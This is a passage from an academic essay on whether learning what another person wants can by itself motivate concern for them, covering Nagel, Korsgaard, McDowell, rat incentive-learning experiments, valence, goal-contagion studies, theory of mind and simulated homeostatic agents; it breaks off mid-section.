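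All of these views are about beliefs that something would be good. The belief that Ahmed wants ice cream isn't of that kind, so to get a motive from it, a philosopher has to show how another person's reason becomes one's own.

### Nagel and the stranger's foot

Nagel starts from prudence. A man knows he will have toothache next month unless he sees a dentist now. Nothing hurts yet, and he may feel no urge to go. Nagel thinks next month's pain gives him a reason to go today that doesn't depend on any present desire, provided he sees the present as one time among others. He thinks altruism has the same structure, with persons in place of times. It is a requirement of reason, "not an affective state", and it applies to anyone who recognises that other people are real. *Nagel's Internalism* quotes his book's definition of pure altruism as the direct influence of one person's interest on another's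 action, simply because that interest is itself a reason.

In outline, the argument goes like this. Someone is standing on a commuter's foot.

1. The commuter doesn't merely dislike the pain. She thinks there is a reason for it to stop.
2. She can describe the scene impersonally, as one in which somebody is standing on somebody's foot and the person underneath happens to be her.
3. If she sees herself as one person among others equally real, she must be able to make the same judgement about the scene under that description.
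4. The judgement is now about a person in pain, so it holds just as well when she is the one standing on a stranger's foot.
5. Accepting that there is a reason to do something already involves some motive to do it. So she has a motive to move.

A person who accepts the first step and refuses the rest seems to treat her own pain as real in a way that other people's isn't. Thomas, in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*, takes the book's core claim to be that anyone who refuses to be moved by moral considerations implicitly endorses a form of solipsism, the view that one's own mind is the only one. This is a serious charge. Parents ask, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?", and it would be odd if that question had no rational force at all.

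But the commuter can instead describe her reason by saying that each person has a reason to stop their own pain. That judgement is impersonal, applies to everyone, and treats the stranger as fully real. It implies that the stranger has a reason to pull his foot away, but not that she has a reason to move. Nagel's argument works only if the reason in step 1 is a reason for *anyone* to stop the pain, and she can recognise that other people exist without understanding it that way. Nagel later gave up the claim that all reasons must take this form.

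A Humean will also question step 5, since the commuter might agree that there is a reason for her to move but feel no inclination to. Hume says that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer one's own lesser good to one's greater. On his view, the man with the toothache goes to the dentist because he cares about his future. Nagel's followers can fairly reply that a man who didn't care would still have a *reason* to go. That may be so, but many people have excellent reasons to see a dentist and still don't go.

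### Korsgaard on reasons as public

Christine Korsgaard, in *The Reasons We Can Share*, sums up Nagel's early position as the claim that if something is good for me to have, I must regard my having it as good absolutely. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues, without relying on absolute goodness, that reasons are public from the start, and that philosophers create the gap between your reasons and mine by imagining reasons as private possessions.

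Korsgaard models her view on Wittgenstein's argument that there couldn't be a language only one person could understand. Words have meaning only if they can be used correctly or incorrectly, and in a purely private language there would be no difference between the two. She thinks reasons can't be purely private either. If you call out my name as I walk away, I can't hear it as mere noise, and I now have to decide whether to keep walking. If you tell me to stop because I am hurting you, I hear a reason to stop, unless I hear your words as mere noise.

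This seems right as a description of what being spoken to is like for most people. But calling a reason "public" can mean either that anyone can understand it or that it counts for anyone who understands it. The comparison with language supports only the first meaning. A chess player understands why her opponent wants to take her queen, and she moves it out of reach. Korsgaard could answer that the players share other reasons, such as those for keeping to the rules, but they share those reasons because they both want to play.

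So your reason becomes mine when I go from understanding what you say to giving it weight. The Humean explanation is that people who hear "you're hurting me" usually dislike hurting others, or dislike being the object of someone's anger. Someone with neither aversion could understand the sentence just as well and use it to learn how to hurt the speaker.

### McDowell on seeing what a situation calls for

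Smith (1989) counts John McDowell, with Mark Platts, among philosophers who think that motivating reasons may consist of cognitive states alone. In *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978), McDowell says that a kind person sees a situation in a distinctive way, and that seeing it that way is enough to explain what she does. On his view, we may add that she wanted to help, but only because she acted, not because we have found a separate desire that helps explain her action.

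Suppose two people at a party both know that another guest is shy and sensitive. One goes over to talk to him and the other tells a joke at his expense. A Humean says that they share a belief and differ in their desires. McDowell says that the joker doesn't fully understand what it *means* for someone to be shy and sensitive. If he did, he would see the guest's discomfort as a reason to be kind, and the joke would no longer tempt him. On this view, the joker knows less than the kind person does, so the case doesn't show that someone could have the same knowledge and be unmoved.

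Lenman (2018), in *The Primacy of the Passions*, argues against the idea that we perceive value. A doctor's injection looks the same whether he is treating the patient or murdering her. Further facts would tell us which, but they too "are still just facts". Warthogs presumably find other warthogs alluring because they like what they see, and we have no reason to think that they detect something we miss. Lenman holds that reasons are "desires seen from inside". When a person has a desire, its object looks important to her, and she thinks about the object rather than the desire.

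McDowell has an answer to the warthogs. He can say that it takes a particular upbringing to see what kindness requires, and that this no more makes it an illusion than the need for musical training makes harmony one. A cruel guest is a harder case. He may notice every flicker of the shy man's embarrassment, more than the kind guest does, and enjoy it. McDowell has to say that he too is missing something, and it is difficult to say what he is missing except that he doesn't mind. (Psychopathy might seem to provide real examples, but whether it does depends on clinical evidence about what psychopaths understand.)

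This is the hardest of the rationalist arguments to refute, but it also gives the least reason to think that a detached watcher would be moved. McDowell claims only that a list of facts about Ahmed would move a reader with the right sensibility, and the Humean thinks that such a sensibility includes desires. Both expect a watcher without that sensibility to be unmoved.

### A desire need not be an inborn one

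The Humean theory requires some desire, but not an inborn desire about other people, as the example of the infant and its mother showed. Hume himself thought that humans have such inborn desires. His examples of calm desires include benevolence, resentment, the love of life and kindness to children, which he calls instincts "originally implanted in our natures". But his argument that reason can't move us doesn't depend on this view of human nature, and would work equally well if the love of life were the only one of these instincts we had.

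Sinhababu's second claim, that reasoning can change desires only if a desire is among its premises, applies only to reasoning. People also acquire desires through habit, association, and growing up. Suppose a man who has never liked dogs moves in with someone who owns one. He walks it every morning as a chore, and two years later he lies awake when it is ill. He was not reasoned into this concern, and no Humean principle rules it out. Perhaps he had an inborn tenderness towards animals that nothing had yet brought out, or perhaps two years of pleasant mornings were enough.

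If reasoning can produce a new desire only from an old one, the first desires must have come from something other than reasoning. But those desires need not have been social, so the Humean theory doesn't settle the developmental claim.

If Nagel's argument worked, it would come closer to settling the question than its failure does. An agent born with no social drive could then acquire a motive to help just by recognising that other people are as real as itself, and the motive would last as long as the recognition did. The gap in his argument removes that route to concern but leaves open the routes that begin with hunger, comfort or a liking for ice cream.

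## How existing desires turn facts into motives

Research on learning in animals and machines explains how a fact and an existing desire combine to produce a new motive. It also shows that this sometimes fails, as when an animal knows how to get something it needs but makes no special effort to get it.

### What watching Ahmed changes

While the watcher looks at the queue, her world model predicts what she will see next and changes when a prediction is wrong. She may have expected the vendor to run out before Ahmed reached the window. After seeing him served, she expects people who queue to get ice cream. She hasn't eaten anything herself, so her reward signal has played no part, and she likes ice cream as much as before.

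Her estimate of how good it would be to *queue* can change, depending on how she arrives at it. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, distinguish two methods. A *model-free* learner stores an estimate of how well each situation or action has turned out in the past, but not what the outcome was. Someone who learned only in this way would not change her estimate after watching Ahmed, since she has never queued there herself. A *model-based* learner predicts what an action would lead to and then evaluates that outcome.

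The philosopher Peter Carruthers (2023) writes in *On Valence* that neuroscientists usually assume a decision combines the value of an outcome, the chance of getting it, and the effort involved. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ice cream is worth 10 to the watcher and the effort of waiting subtracts 2. The value of queuing is then 10 × (chance of success) − 2. If watching Ahmed raises the chance from 0.1 to 0.95, the value of queuing rises from −1 to 7.5, and she joins the queue.

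Suppose Ahmed has forgotten his wallet, and she could buy him an ice cream at a cost to herself of 2. Seeing how long he was willing to wait raises her estimate of the chance that it would please him, again from 0.1 to 0.95. His pleasure, if it happens, counts as 1, multiplied by a weight for how much it matters to her for its own sake.

| Plan | Before watching | After watching |
|---|---|---|
| Queue, if ice cream is worth 10 | 10 × 0.1 − 2 = −1 | 10 × 0.95 − 2 = 7.5 |
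| Queue, if ice cream is worth 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Buy Ahmed one, with weight 3 | 3 × 0.1 − 2 = −1.7 | 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 0.85 |
| Buy Ahmed one, with weight 0 | −2 | −2 |

If an agent gives Ahmed's happiness a weight of 0, learning what pleases him will not by itself motivate her. She might still buy him an ice cream if she learned that he would drive her home when happy, but she would be doing it for the lift.

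A weight of 2 is not enough either, because 2 × 0.95 − 2 is −0.1. So someone who cares a little about Ahmed could be almost sure that he would enjoy the ice cream and still not help. The weight could also be negative. If it is −3, and knocking the ice cream out of his hand costs her 2, becoming surer that he would enjoy it raises the value of knocking it away from −1.7 to 0.85.

In these sums, we assumed what the Humean wants to prove, that learning about Ahmed changes the chances but not the values of 10 and 3. The sums show that the Humean picture is consistent, but not that real animals work this way. To test whether they do, we need an experiment in which facts and evaluations can vary independently.

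### A lever that meant salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, kept the facts the same and changed what rats needed. They fitted twelve rats with tubes that squirted liquid into their mouths. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then the rat got a squirt of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar water, and a third lever signalled nothing. Touching the levers had no effect on what the rats received.

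After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and retreated from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall. The experimenters then injected them with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt shortage, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, the experimenters showed them the levers without giving them any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, but didn't become any keener on the other two levers.

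The rats did not taste salt in their new state until after this test. They then responded to the strong solution mostly with the tongue movements rats make to pleasant tastes, and overnight they drank about 21 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with under 3 ml normally. Once their salt levels recovered, they at least partly resumed avoiding the lever, without having tasted the strong solution again.

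The rats' motive came from a new need, without their learning anything new about the lever, whereas the watcher in the queue gets hers from a new fact while her liking stays the same. As Dayan and Berridge point out, a stored average of the rats' past experience would still have been negative on the morning of the test. The rats must therefore have stored that the lever meant *salt*, not just that it meant something bad. *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar change in the opposite direction. Once rats had eaten their fill, a cue for food quickly came to trigger less release of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in motivation, without further pairing of the two.

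One way to model this, from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues' *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), is to add a term for the state of the body to a cue's learned value. In simplified form, the pull of a cue is r + log κ, where r is its learned value and κ reflects the current need. κ is 1 in the state in which the animal was trained, so log κ is 0 and the cue keeps its learned value. A large enough κ makes the total positive even when r is negative. But the formula doesn't explain why only the salt lever became more attractive. That requires the rat to have stored which lever went with salt.

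In *Reward Bases*, Millidge, Song and colleagues model an animal that learns a separate value for each type of reward and weights each value by its current need for that reward. If the weight on salt goes from negative to positive, everything that predicts salt becomes attractive at once. The weight on Ahmed's pleasure works the same way in the sums above. The model also shows that an animal could produce the salt result without imagining the future in any detail.

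The experiment was small, and Steven Byrnes raises a doubt about it in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*. The rats may have been slightly short of salt now and then while growing up, and their feed was presumably a little salty. They might have learned that salt is good when they lack it, and generalised to the strong solution. Byrnes thinks it more likely that the rule is inborn, because a shortage of salt can kill and learning about it by trial and error would be too dangerous.

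If Byrnes is right about that, a fact can produce a motive long after someone learns it, provided that the evaluation exists when she uses the fact. When the rats learned about the lever, they had no liking for strong salt, only a disposition to want it under conditions that had never arisen. In principle, a person could spend years learning what pleases other people, with no interest in pleasing them, and begin to act on all of it when something in her changed.

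This also makes it harder to judge the case of Roberta, the student moved by a film about textile workers. The rats showed no sign of wanting strong salt until the day they needed it, so Roberta's earlier lack of visible concern about hardship is weak evidence that she had no disposition to care.

### When rats have to taste it first

Other experiments seem to contradict the salt result. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes one in which Dickinson and Dawson trained hungry rats to press a lever and pull a chain. One action produced sugar water and the other food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them without delivering either reward. Although a thirsty rat ought to prefer the action that used to produce a drink, the rats did so only if they had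 previously had both the sugar water and the pellets while thirsty.

An animal has to consume something in a given bodily state before its value in that state can guide what the animal does to get it. Psychologists call this *incentive learning*. Lopez and colleagues found it in rats that they had trained, while thirsty, to press a lever for a flavoured drink. They let some of the rats drink as much water as they wanted, then tested them with the lever producing nothing. Of the rats given water, those that had only ever had the flavoured drink when thirsty pressed 107% as often as in their last training session, as if they were still thirsty, while those that had also had it when they weren't thirsty pressed only 40% as often.

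In a further experiment, the rats worked for one drink by lever and another by chain. They had previously tried only one of the drinks when they weren't thirsty. When the experimenters tested them without thirst, the rats cut back mainly on the action that had produced that drink. So they knew which action led to which drink, but had lacked an up-to-date value for the drink.

The salt-deprived rats did not need a taste first, perhaps because they were responding to a *cue*. Dayan and Berridge suggest that such a response can draw directly on the current state of the animal's body, whereas an animal choosing an action may value the outcome by remembering how it felt before. An accidental finding by Balleine complicates this. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food when hungry kept pressing it when they were full, but they seldom opened the flap to get the food. Both are actions, but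 only the lever press, which was further from the food, failed to reflect that the rats were full.

Byrnes thinks a reward's distance matters. In his account, inborn circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem determine that water is good when you are thirsty, but they get information about the future only through predictions of bodily events such as salivating, and these predictions fade quickly with time and distraction. Another part of the brain stores a rat's knowledge that a lever leads to sugar water. Nothing connects that knowledge to the inborn circuits until the rat has drunk the sugar water while thirsty.

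An earlier study by Dickinson and Nicholas, which Byrnes describes, counts against the alternative explanation that the results differed because one experiment used a need for salt and the others used hunger and thirst. For some rats, pressing a lever gave access to salt water. For others, it gave access to plain water, and salt water became available without a press. When the experimenters made all the rats short of salt and disconnected the lever, both groups pressed it equally often. The need made them more active in a place where they had found salt, but it didn't lead them specifically to the action that had produced it.

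Something similar can happen to people. Dickinson once ate watermelon on holiday in Sicily, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. Byrnes used the story to illustrate how short-range these bodily predictions are, but added in January 2026 that this was too simple. After the gagging, just thinking about watermelon would presumably have made Dickinson feel sick, so in humans at least, some bodily predictions must reach further.

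These experiments have not shown that other people's pleasure works the same way as a drink. But if it does, the watcher could know that an ice cream would please Ahmed and be disposed to enjoy his pleasure, yet have no motivation to buy him one until she had done something similar before. Until then, she would have an evaluation and a relevant fact but no motive.

### Valence

In Byrnes's account, someone looking at an ice cream queue relies on a signal called *valence* instead of multiplying chances by values. The introduction to the *Valence series* describes valence as the brain's running evaluation of whatever thought it is having. If the valence is positive, the thought stays, and if the thought is a plan to do something now, the person probably does it. If the valence is negative, the brain drops the thought and finds another, partly at random.

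Applied to the queue, this goes roughly as follows:

1. The watcher thinks of having an ice cream. The thought has positive valence because she has enjoyed ice cream before, so it stays.
2. Because she has watched Ahmed, a more definite thought occurs to her, of standing behind him and getting one.
3. This thought is attractive too, because it includes the ice cream, and she starts walking.

Byrnes says that a thought gets its valence in one of two ways. An innate drive may set it on the spot, as when a hungry person starts to eat. Otherwise the brain guesses from the valence of similar thoughts in the past, and the guess stands unless a drive overrides it. The guesses can also spread. According to *Valence & Normativity*, if one thought often leads to another, the first takes on some of the valence of the second. So if thinking of Ahmed keeps reminding the watcher of ice cream, she may come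 to like the thought of Ahmed a little more. Watching therefore doesn't leave all her evaluations untouched, although in this case the new liking comes from the old one. (Whether real concern for a person could grow in this way is a separate question.)

Unlike the sums in the table, valence belongs to a thought, not to an action or an outcome. In Byrnes's example, going to the gym can appeal to someone when she thinks of it as keeping a New Year's resolution and be unappealing when she thinks of the noise and the smell. Similarly, the watcher might buy Ahmed an ice cream if she is thinking about his face but not if she is thinking about the price, without having learned anything in between. Valence is also different from pleasure. Going upstairs to fetch a sweater isn't enjoyable, but a cold person finds the thought motivating and goes.

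Byrnes says it should feel "almost tautological" that we do things exactly when the thought of doing them has positive valence. So valence, like "desire" in its broadest sense, can't settle the dispute about the Humean theory. Byrnes's claim that all valence ultimately comes from innate drives is more substantial. Byrnes adds that when people want justice for the oppressed, the drives behind this are "almost certainly" *social* ones. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the mechanism, which lets valence spread from hunger as easily as from compassion.

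Carruthers instead argues that valence *represents* how good or bad something is for the organism, much as you can glance at a crowd and roughly sense its size without counting. He disagrees with philosophers who think valence is a kind of command, "more of this!" or "less of this!", directed at one's own experience. If the horror of a road accident were a command to have less of the experience, people would look away, but many stare. He also points out that the brain areas that carry valence are mostly not the ones that plan and control movement, where one would expect commands.

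Byrnes's valence acts rather like an instruction to keep or drop a thought, though it isn't a command about experience, so the accident is awkward for Byrnes too. Byrnes answers that involuntary attention, a separate mechanism, can hold an unpleasant thought in place. This is plausible, since people with anxious thoughts often try to get rid of them and fail, but it means that valence alone doesn't determine which thoughts stay.

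The disagreement affects whether anyone can have concern in the strict sense. Carruthers notes that if valence consists of commands about one's own experience, and all decisions depend on valence, then people act only to get certain experiences for themselves. The watcher with a weight of 3 would then be acting to get the experience of seeing Ahmed pleased. On Carruthers's own view, she can value Ahmed's pleasure itself. Byrnes's account also allows this, because the thought she keeps can be about Ahmed.

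If Carruthers is right, Hume was wrong to say that passions don't represent anything, and an evaluation can be mistaken. But this gives little support to the idea that facts about Ahmed could motivate by themselves. On his view, valence represents value to the organism, and natural selection has fixed the starting points, which include eating when hungry and, in humans, signs of being liked or admired. Ahmed's pleasure would register as good only if evolution or learning had linked it to one of these starting points.

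Carruthers also mentions evidence that beliefs can alter evaluations directly. Wine tastes better to people who expect it to taste good, and jumping out of an aeroplane is terrifying or exhilarating depending on whether you believe your parachute works. So the 10 in the ice cream example can partly depend on what the watcher learns. If she takes a long queue as a sign that the ice cream is excellent, she may enjoy it more. However, she would be relying on other people's judgement about something she already likes. Testing whether seeing someone pursue a goal can make an observer want it too requires a different kind of experiment.

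## Whether people adopt goals by seeing others pursue them

*Goal contagion* is the claim that people who see someone act infer the person's goal and start pursuing it themselves, without deciding to and often without noticing. Aarts, Gollwitzer and Hassin (2004) introduced the idea and reported the first experiments on it in *Goal Contagion*. If contagion happened regardless of what the observer already wanted, it would be a counterexample to the motivational claim, because a belief about another person would have produced a motive without any desire.

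Someone who takes on another person's goal first *infers* it ("he wants to earn money") and then *adopts* it ("I'll try to earn some"). It is hard to tell these steps apart by watching behaviour. For example, toddlers who watch an adult repeatedly fail to put a ring over a stick will do it themselves as often as toddlers who saw her succeed. They have probably worked out what she was trying to do, but they may just be copying the movement, without wanting what she wanted.

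### Johan's farm job

To rule out copying, Aarts and colleagues gave observers a different way to reach the goal. In their first experiment, 83 Dutch undergraduates read a short story about Johan, who was planning a holiday with friends. In one version he first went to work on a farm, and in the other he did voluntary work. Neither version mentioned earning money. The students then did a mouse-clicking task, knowing that if enough time was left they could earn some money in a final task. Later, they said whether they had enough money for daily life. Their average times on the clicking task were:

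| | Read about voluntary work | Read about farm work |
|---|---|---|
| Had enough money | 119.9 seconds | 120.0 seconds |
| Did not have enough | 122.0 seconds | 111.0 seconds |

The farm story affected only students who were short of money, and they didn't report trying any harder than the others. The evidence that being short of money made a difference was borderline for clicking speed but stronger for how quickly students dismissed the message about the final task.

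In two further experiments, heterosexual male students read about Bas, who is in a bar when he meets a woman he knew at college and seems to want to sleep with her. Afterwards, the students gave feedback on a dull computer task. They put more effort into it than students who had read a neutral story if they thought a woman called Ellen had designed the task, but not if they thought a man called Edwin had. The effect remained after a five-minute break.

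The last three experiments added a version of the story in which Bas was already in a serious relationship. Students who read it were no more helpful to the female designer than students who read the neutral story. But when Aarts and colleagues asked other students what Bas was trying to do, those students put sex near the top of the list whether or not he was in a relationship. So even in the experiments that introduced goal contagion, people sometimes inferred a goal without adopting it.

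Aarts and colleagues also tested whether the story made casual sex more attractive. They gave students a second and a half to say whether they wanted to do various things, including "making a pass at someone". On average, students said yes to 92% of the sexual activities after the original story, 89% after the neutral one, and 63% after the version in which Bas was being unfaithful. They conclude that the original story brought an existing goal to mind without making it more desirable, though with 89% as the starting point, there was little room for an increase.

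If so, goal contagion requires people to already see the goal as good or bad, but it doesn't require them to want to fit in. The students short of money already wanted money, and those who read about the unfaithful Bas presumably already disapproved of infidelity.

### Larger studies find less

Corcoran, Brohmer and colleagues (2020), in *When your goals inspire my goals*, repeated the test with money in three experiments on 840 students in total. They preregistered the experiments by publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the hoped-for result.

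In the first experiment, 160 students read about someone who planned either to work in a supermarket or to volunteer at a community centre. When asked what this person was trying to achieve, 83.8% of those who read about the supermarket said earning money, compared with 8.8% of those who read about the community centre.

The last experiment tested whether 300 students would pursue money themselves after reading one of the stories. At least three days beforehand, they had rated their agreement with statements such as "Earning money is important". In the laboratory, they read the story and then searched grids for particular characters, knowing they could earn something extra if they had time left. The extra task was counting symbols, and a better score earned more tickets in a draw for €50.

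Students who had read about the supermarket job did no better on either task, and if anything did slightly worse. Students who valued money more did not respond more to the story. Corcoran and colleagues also analysed a larger group of 378, including some students they had left out of the main analysis. Given their assumptions about how big an effect might be, the results for the first task were 6.9 times as likely if the story had no effect as if it had one. For the second task, they were 4.7 times as likely.

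A defender of goal contagion could reply that the first step, in which the theory requires people to infer the goal automatically, had failed. Corcoran and colleagues asked about the goal only after the tasks, so some students may not have worked it out until then. The researchers did try to detect the inference earlier by giving students 30 seconds to write one-syllable words beginning with G, but *Geld* ("money") seldom came up after either story. As they point out, though, tests like this can't distinguish between thinking about money, thinking that someone else wants it, and wanting it oneself.

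A Humean need not expect an effect here. The watcher who saw Ahmed served learned that queuing leads to ice cream, but a student who reads that a stranger works in a supermarket learns nothing about earning money in a laboratory. On the expected-value account, neither her chance of success nor the value of the money has changed, so she has no new reason to work faster.

*Do behavioral observations make people catch the goal?* (Brohmer, Eckerstorfer and colleagues, 2021) combined 48 results from 4,751 participants, covering goals from dieting to casual sex. Seeing others pursue a goal had a small average effect of 0.30 standard deviations. Ordinary published studies averaged 0.42, but unpublished studies and those that journals had reviewed before data collection averaged −0.01. We would expect this pattern if journals mostly publish studies that find an effect. One correction for such bias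 reduced the estimate to 0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.32. Five other methods gave estimates between −0.12 and 0.33.

If the estimate of 0.15 is right, about 20 people would have to see a goal pursued for one of them to be affected, and a new experiment would need about 1,100 participants to detect this reliably. The difference between published and unpublished results is large, but the comparison isn't perfect, because the unpublished studies came from Brohmer's own laboratory and some tested goals, such as exercise, that no published study had used. Brohmer and colleagues also found no sign that goals most people share are more contagious than unusual ones, which is surprising if contagion depends on valuing the goal.

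A later and much larger analysis, *Priming Behavior* (2022), gives more support to the idea that reminders affect behaviour. It combines 867 results from experiments that measure what people do after they come across an incidental reminder, such as the word "succeed". The average effect was 0.38 standard deviations and remained stable under corrections for publication bias. For reminders of a behaviour or goal, making the behaviour less valuable weakened the effect, which fits the idea that reminders work through existing evaluations. But people can't learn what anyone else wants from a word on a screen, so the result doesn't show that inferring another person's goal has the same effect.

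A wish to fit in might also contribute. Corcoran and colleagues list group membership, gratitude and social power among the factors that earlier studies linked to contagion. All three concern people's relationships with each other, but these findings come from the same literature whose average effect shrinks so much after correction.

The evidence for goal contagion is therefore too weak to refute the motivational claim. Even if the original results are real, they mostly show that people pursue what they already want when reminded of it.

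### Wanting what someone else reaches for

Children often run after the same toy even when identical toys are available. Lebreton and colleagues (2012) looked for a similar tendency in adults. *Mimetic desire in autism spectrum disorder* (Forgeot d'Arc, Vinckier and colleagues, 2016) describes and reuses their method. Participants watch short videos of objects such as food, clothes and tools, each of which comes in two colours. In one video the object is the goal of someone's action, while in the other it isn't, although a person may be present or the object may move by itself. The videos never show the face of the person acting, so participants can't see whether that person looks pleased. Participants then rate how much they would like to have each object.

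Lebreton and colleagues found that people rated objects higher, by an average of 0.18 standard deviations, when someone had acted to get them. Reading about Bas, by contrast, had not made casual sex noticeably more desirable. But preferring the green mug to the yellow one because someone reached for it is a small change in an existing interest in mugs. The participant might also take the reaching as a sign that the green mug is better.

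Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues expected the effect to be weaker in autistic people, who are often less responsive to social influence. They tested 20 autistic adults and 19 others, and found almost identical effects of 0.081 and 0.082. The size of the effect was also unrelated to how much pleasure participants said they took in social life. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on enjoying other people's company.

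But the study was too small to establish this. The effects were less than half the size of Lebreton's, although the researchers had chosen the 60 pairs of objects that had worked best before. With about 20 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between groups is roughly 0.12, which is larger than the effect. Forgeot d'Arc and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference would take more than 20,000 people per group, but this assumes the tiny difference they observed is the true one. Autistic people who take less pleasure in company may also still have other social drives.

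### Learning how patient someone is

People differ in how long they will wait for a larger sum of money. In a common model, an amount A after a delay of D days is worth A / (1 + kD) today, where k is the person's *discount rate*. For example, £20 in 50 days is worth about £13.30 today if k = 0.01 and about £5.70 if k = 0.05, so someone offered £10 now instead would wait in the first case and take the £10 in the second.

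In *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability*, Garvert, Moutoussis and colleagues (2015) asked 27 volunteers to make such choices for themselves, then for a partner, and then for themselves again. After each choice for the partner, volunteers learned what the partner had chosen. The researchers simulated the partner's choices, using a discount rate very different from the volunteer's own, but the volunteers thought the partner was a person in the next room. When they chose for themselves again, their own discount rates had moved towards the partner's.

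Two variations help to explain why volunteers' discount rates shifted. In one, the rates also shifted when volunteers knew they were choosing for a computer, so a wish to fit in is probably not the explanation (although people do sometimes treat computers socially). In the other, volunteers saw the same kind of display and pressed the same buttons, but they were learning where a dot lay relative to an invisible line, not what anybody preferred. Their discount rates didn't shift, so repeating the responses was not enough to cause the change.

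Garvert and colleagues suggest that the same brain cells calculate the value of delayed money whoever it is for, so learning to predict the partner's choices also changes how volunteers value money for themselves. In brain scans of a second group, responses to valuing things for oneself and for a new partner became more alike during learning, and people with a larger change in this similarity tended to shift their preferences more. This evidence is correlational, but if the explanation is right, the shift requires neither reasoning nor any wish to resemble the partner.

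This is the best evidence here that learning what someone else wants can directly change an observer's evaluations. It complicates the ice cream queue calculation, where watching changed the chances but not the values. It doesn't refute the motivational claim, though, because the volunteers already wanted money both now and later. They changed how they traded one off against the other, but didn't come to want anything they had previously been indifferent to.

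### Other people's choices as evidence

In *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want*, Moutoussis, Dolan and Dayan (2016) propose another explanation. People may be unsure of their own tastes and treat others' preferences as evidence about them. For example, the watcher may never have tried pistachio ice cream, but if Ahmed loves it and people's tastes tend to be similar, she will probably like it more than she expected.

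A standard formula for combining uncertain estimates shows how far she should change her mind:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (Ahmed's rating − old estimate)

The weight w is u / (u + d), where u is her uncertainty about her own taste and d is how poorly Ahmed's taste predicts hers (both measured as variances). Suppose she expects to rate pistachio 4 out of 10, Ahmed rates it 8, u is 4 and d is 12. Then w is 0.25, and her estimate rises to 5. If she had eaten pistachio every week for years, u would be close to 0 and his rating would barely change her estimate.

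Moutoussis and colleagues derive a test from this idea. If people's choices vary because they are unsure of their tastes, those whose choices vary most should also shift most towards someone else's tastes. The shared brain cells explain more easily than this idea does why Garvert's volunteers shifted towards a computer, since a computer's patience seems to be little evidence of one's own.

To use other people's choices as evidence, the watcher must already value something, in this case eating food she enjoys. She needn't want to fit in or care about Ahmed, just as a completely selfish diner has good reason to read restaurant reviews.

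In most of these experiments, people could only come to want the same kind of thing *for themselves*. Two children who both want the red lorry share a goal in this sense, and they will probably fight over it. If the watcher adopts Ahmed's desire for ice cream, she may join the queue and hope he doesn't take the last cone, whereas concern for Ahmed would mean wanting him to have it.

Helping is an exception, because someone who adopts that goal may do others some good. Corcoran and colleagues describe an experiment by Dik and Aarts in which people watched an animated film of a large ball looking for a ladder to help a small ball free its kite. The more doors the large ball tried, the more willing the viewers were to fill in an extra questionnaire without pay. However, Brohmer and colleagues found no good evidence that helpful goals spread more readily than selfish ones. They also note that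 recent studies with larger samples, including their own on helping, often found effects close to zero.

Even a reliable effect would not settle the developmental claim, because viewers with ordinary social drives may already have wanted to be helpful, and the film may only have reminded them of that goal.

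## Understanding other minds without caring about them

People have to work out what someone else's goal is before they can adopt it. If understanding other minds were enough to motivate helping, people who are good at understanding others should also tend to be kind, and an agent that could see exactly how hungry its companion was should be inclined to feed it. Psychologists have tested the first prediction in children, and computer scientists have tested the second in simulated agents.

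### Predicting what someone will do

Suppose an ice cream van moves from the north gate of a park to the south gate while Ahmed is on the phone. A watcher knows that Ahmed saw the van at the north gate, that he missed the move, and that he wants ice cream. She infers that he believes the van is still at the north gate and predicts that he will walk there.

She can act on this prediction by calling out to him or, if she wants the last cone herself, by keeping quiet and walking south. A pickpocket who made the same prediction could wait at the north gate. A hunter similarly works out where a deer feels safe and hides nearby. Each of them does better with a more accurate prediction, but Ahmed benefits only if someone calls out to him.

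Psychologists usually test theory of mind with false beliefs like Ahmed's. If Ahmed knew where the van was, a child who also knew could predict his route without thinking about his mind. In one standard test, an experimenter shows a child a pencil box, asks what is inside, and then reveals that it doesn't contain pencils. The child has to say what someone who hasn't looked inside will think it contains. To answer "pencils", the child must separate what the other person believes from what is true.

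Younger preschoolers tend to get such questions wrong, and older ones tend to get them right. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) combined 178 studies in *Meta-analysis of theory-of-mind development* and concluded that children's understanding of belief changes at this age, and that the younger ones aren't just confused by the tasks. Researchers give older children harder problems, such as explaining why a character in a story is bluffing.

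None of these tests measures whether the child cares. A child can pass the pencil-box test and look forward to the next person's disappointment.

### An agent with food and a hungry partner

In experiments, capuchin monkeys sometimes pass food through a mesh to a monkey that has none. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man built a simulation based on these experiments to find out what an artificial agent would need in order to share. They extended it in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025).

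Their agents learn by trial and error to keep their bodies in a good state. An agent's *drive*, D, measures how far its energy is from the ideal level, and its reward at each step is the amount by which the drive has fallen:

reward = β × (D before − D after)

Here β is a positive constant that sets the scale. Eating when hungry brings a reward, becoming hungry brings a penalty, and no change in hunger brings neither.

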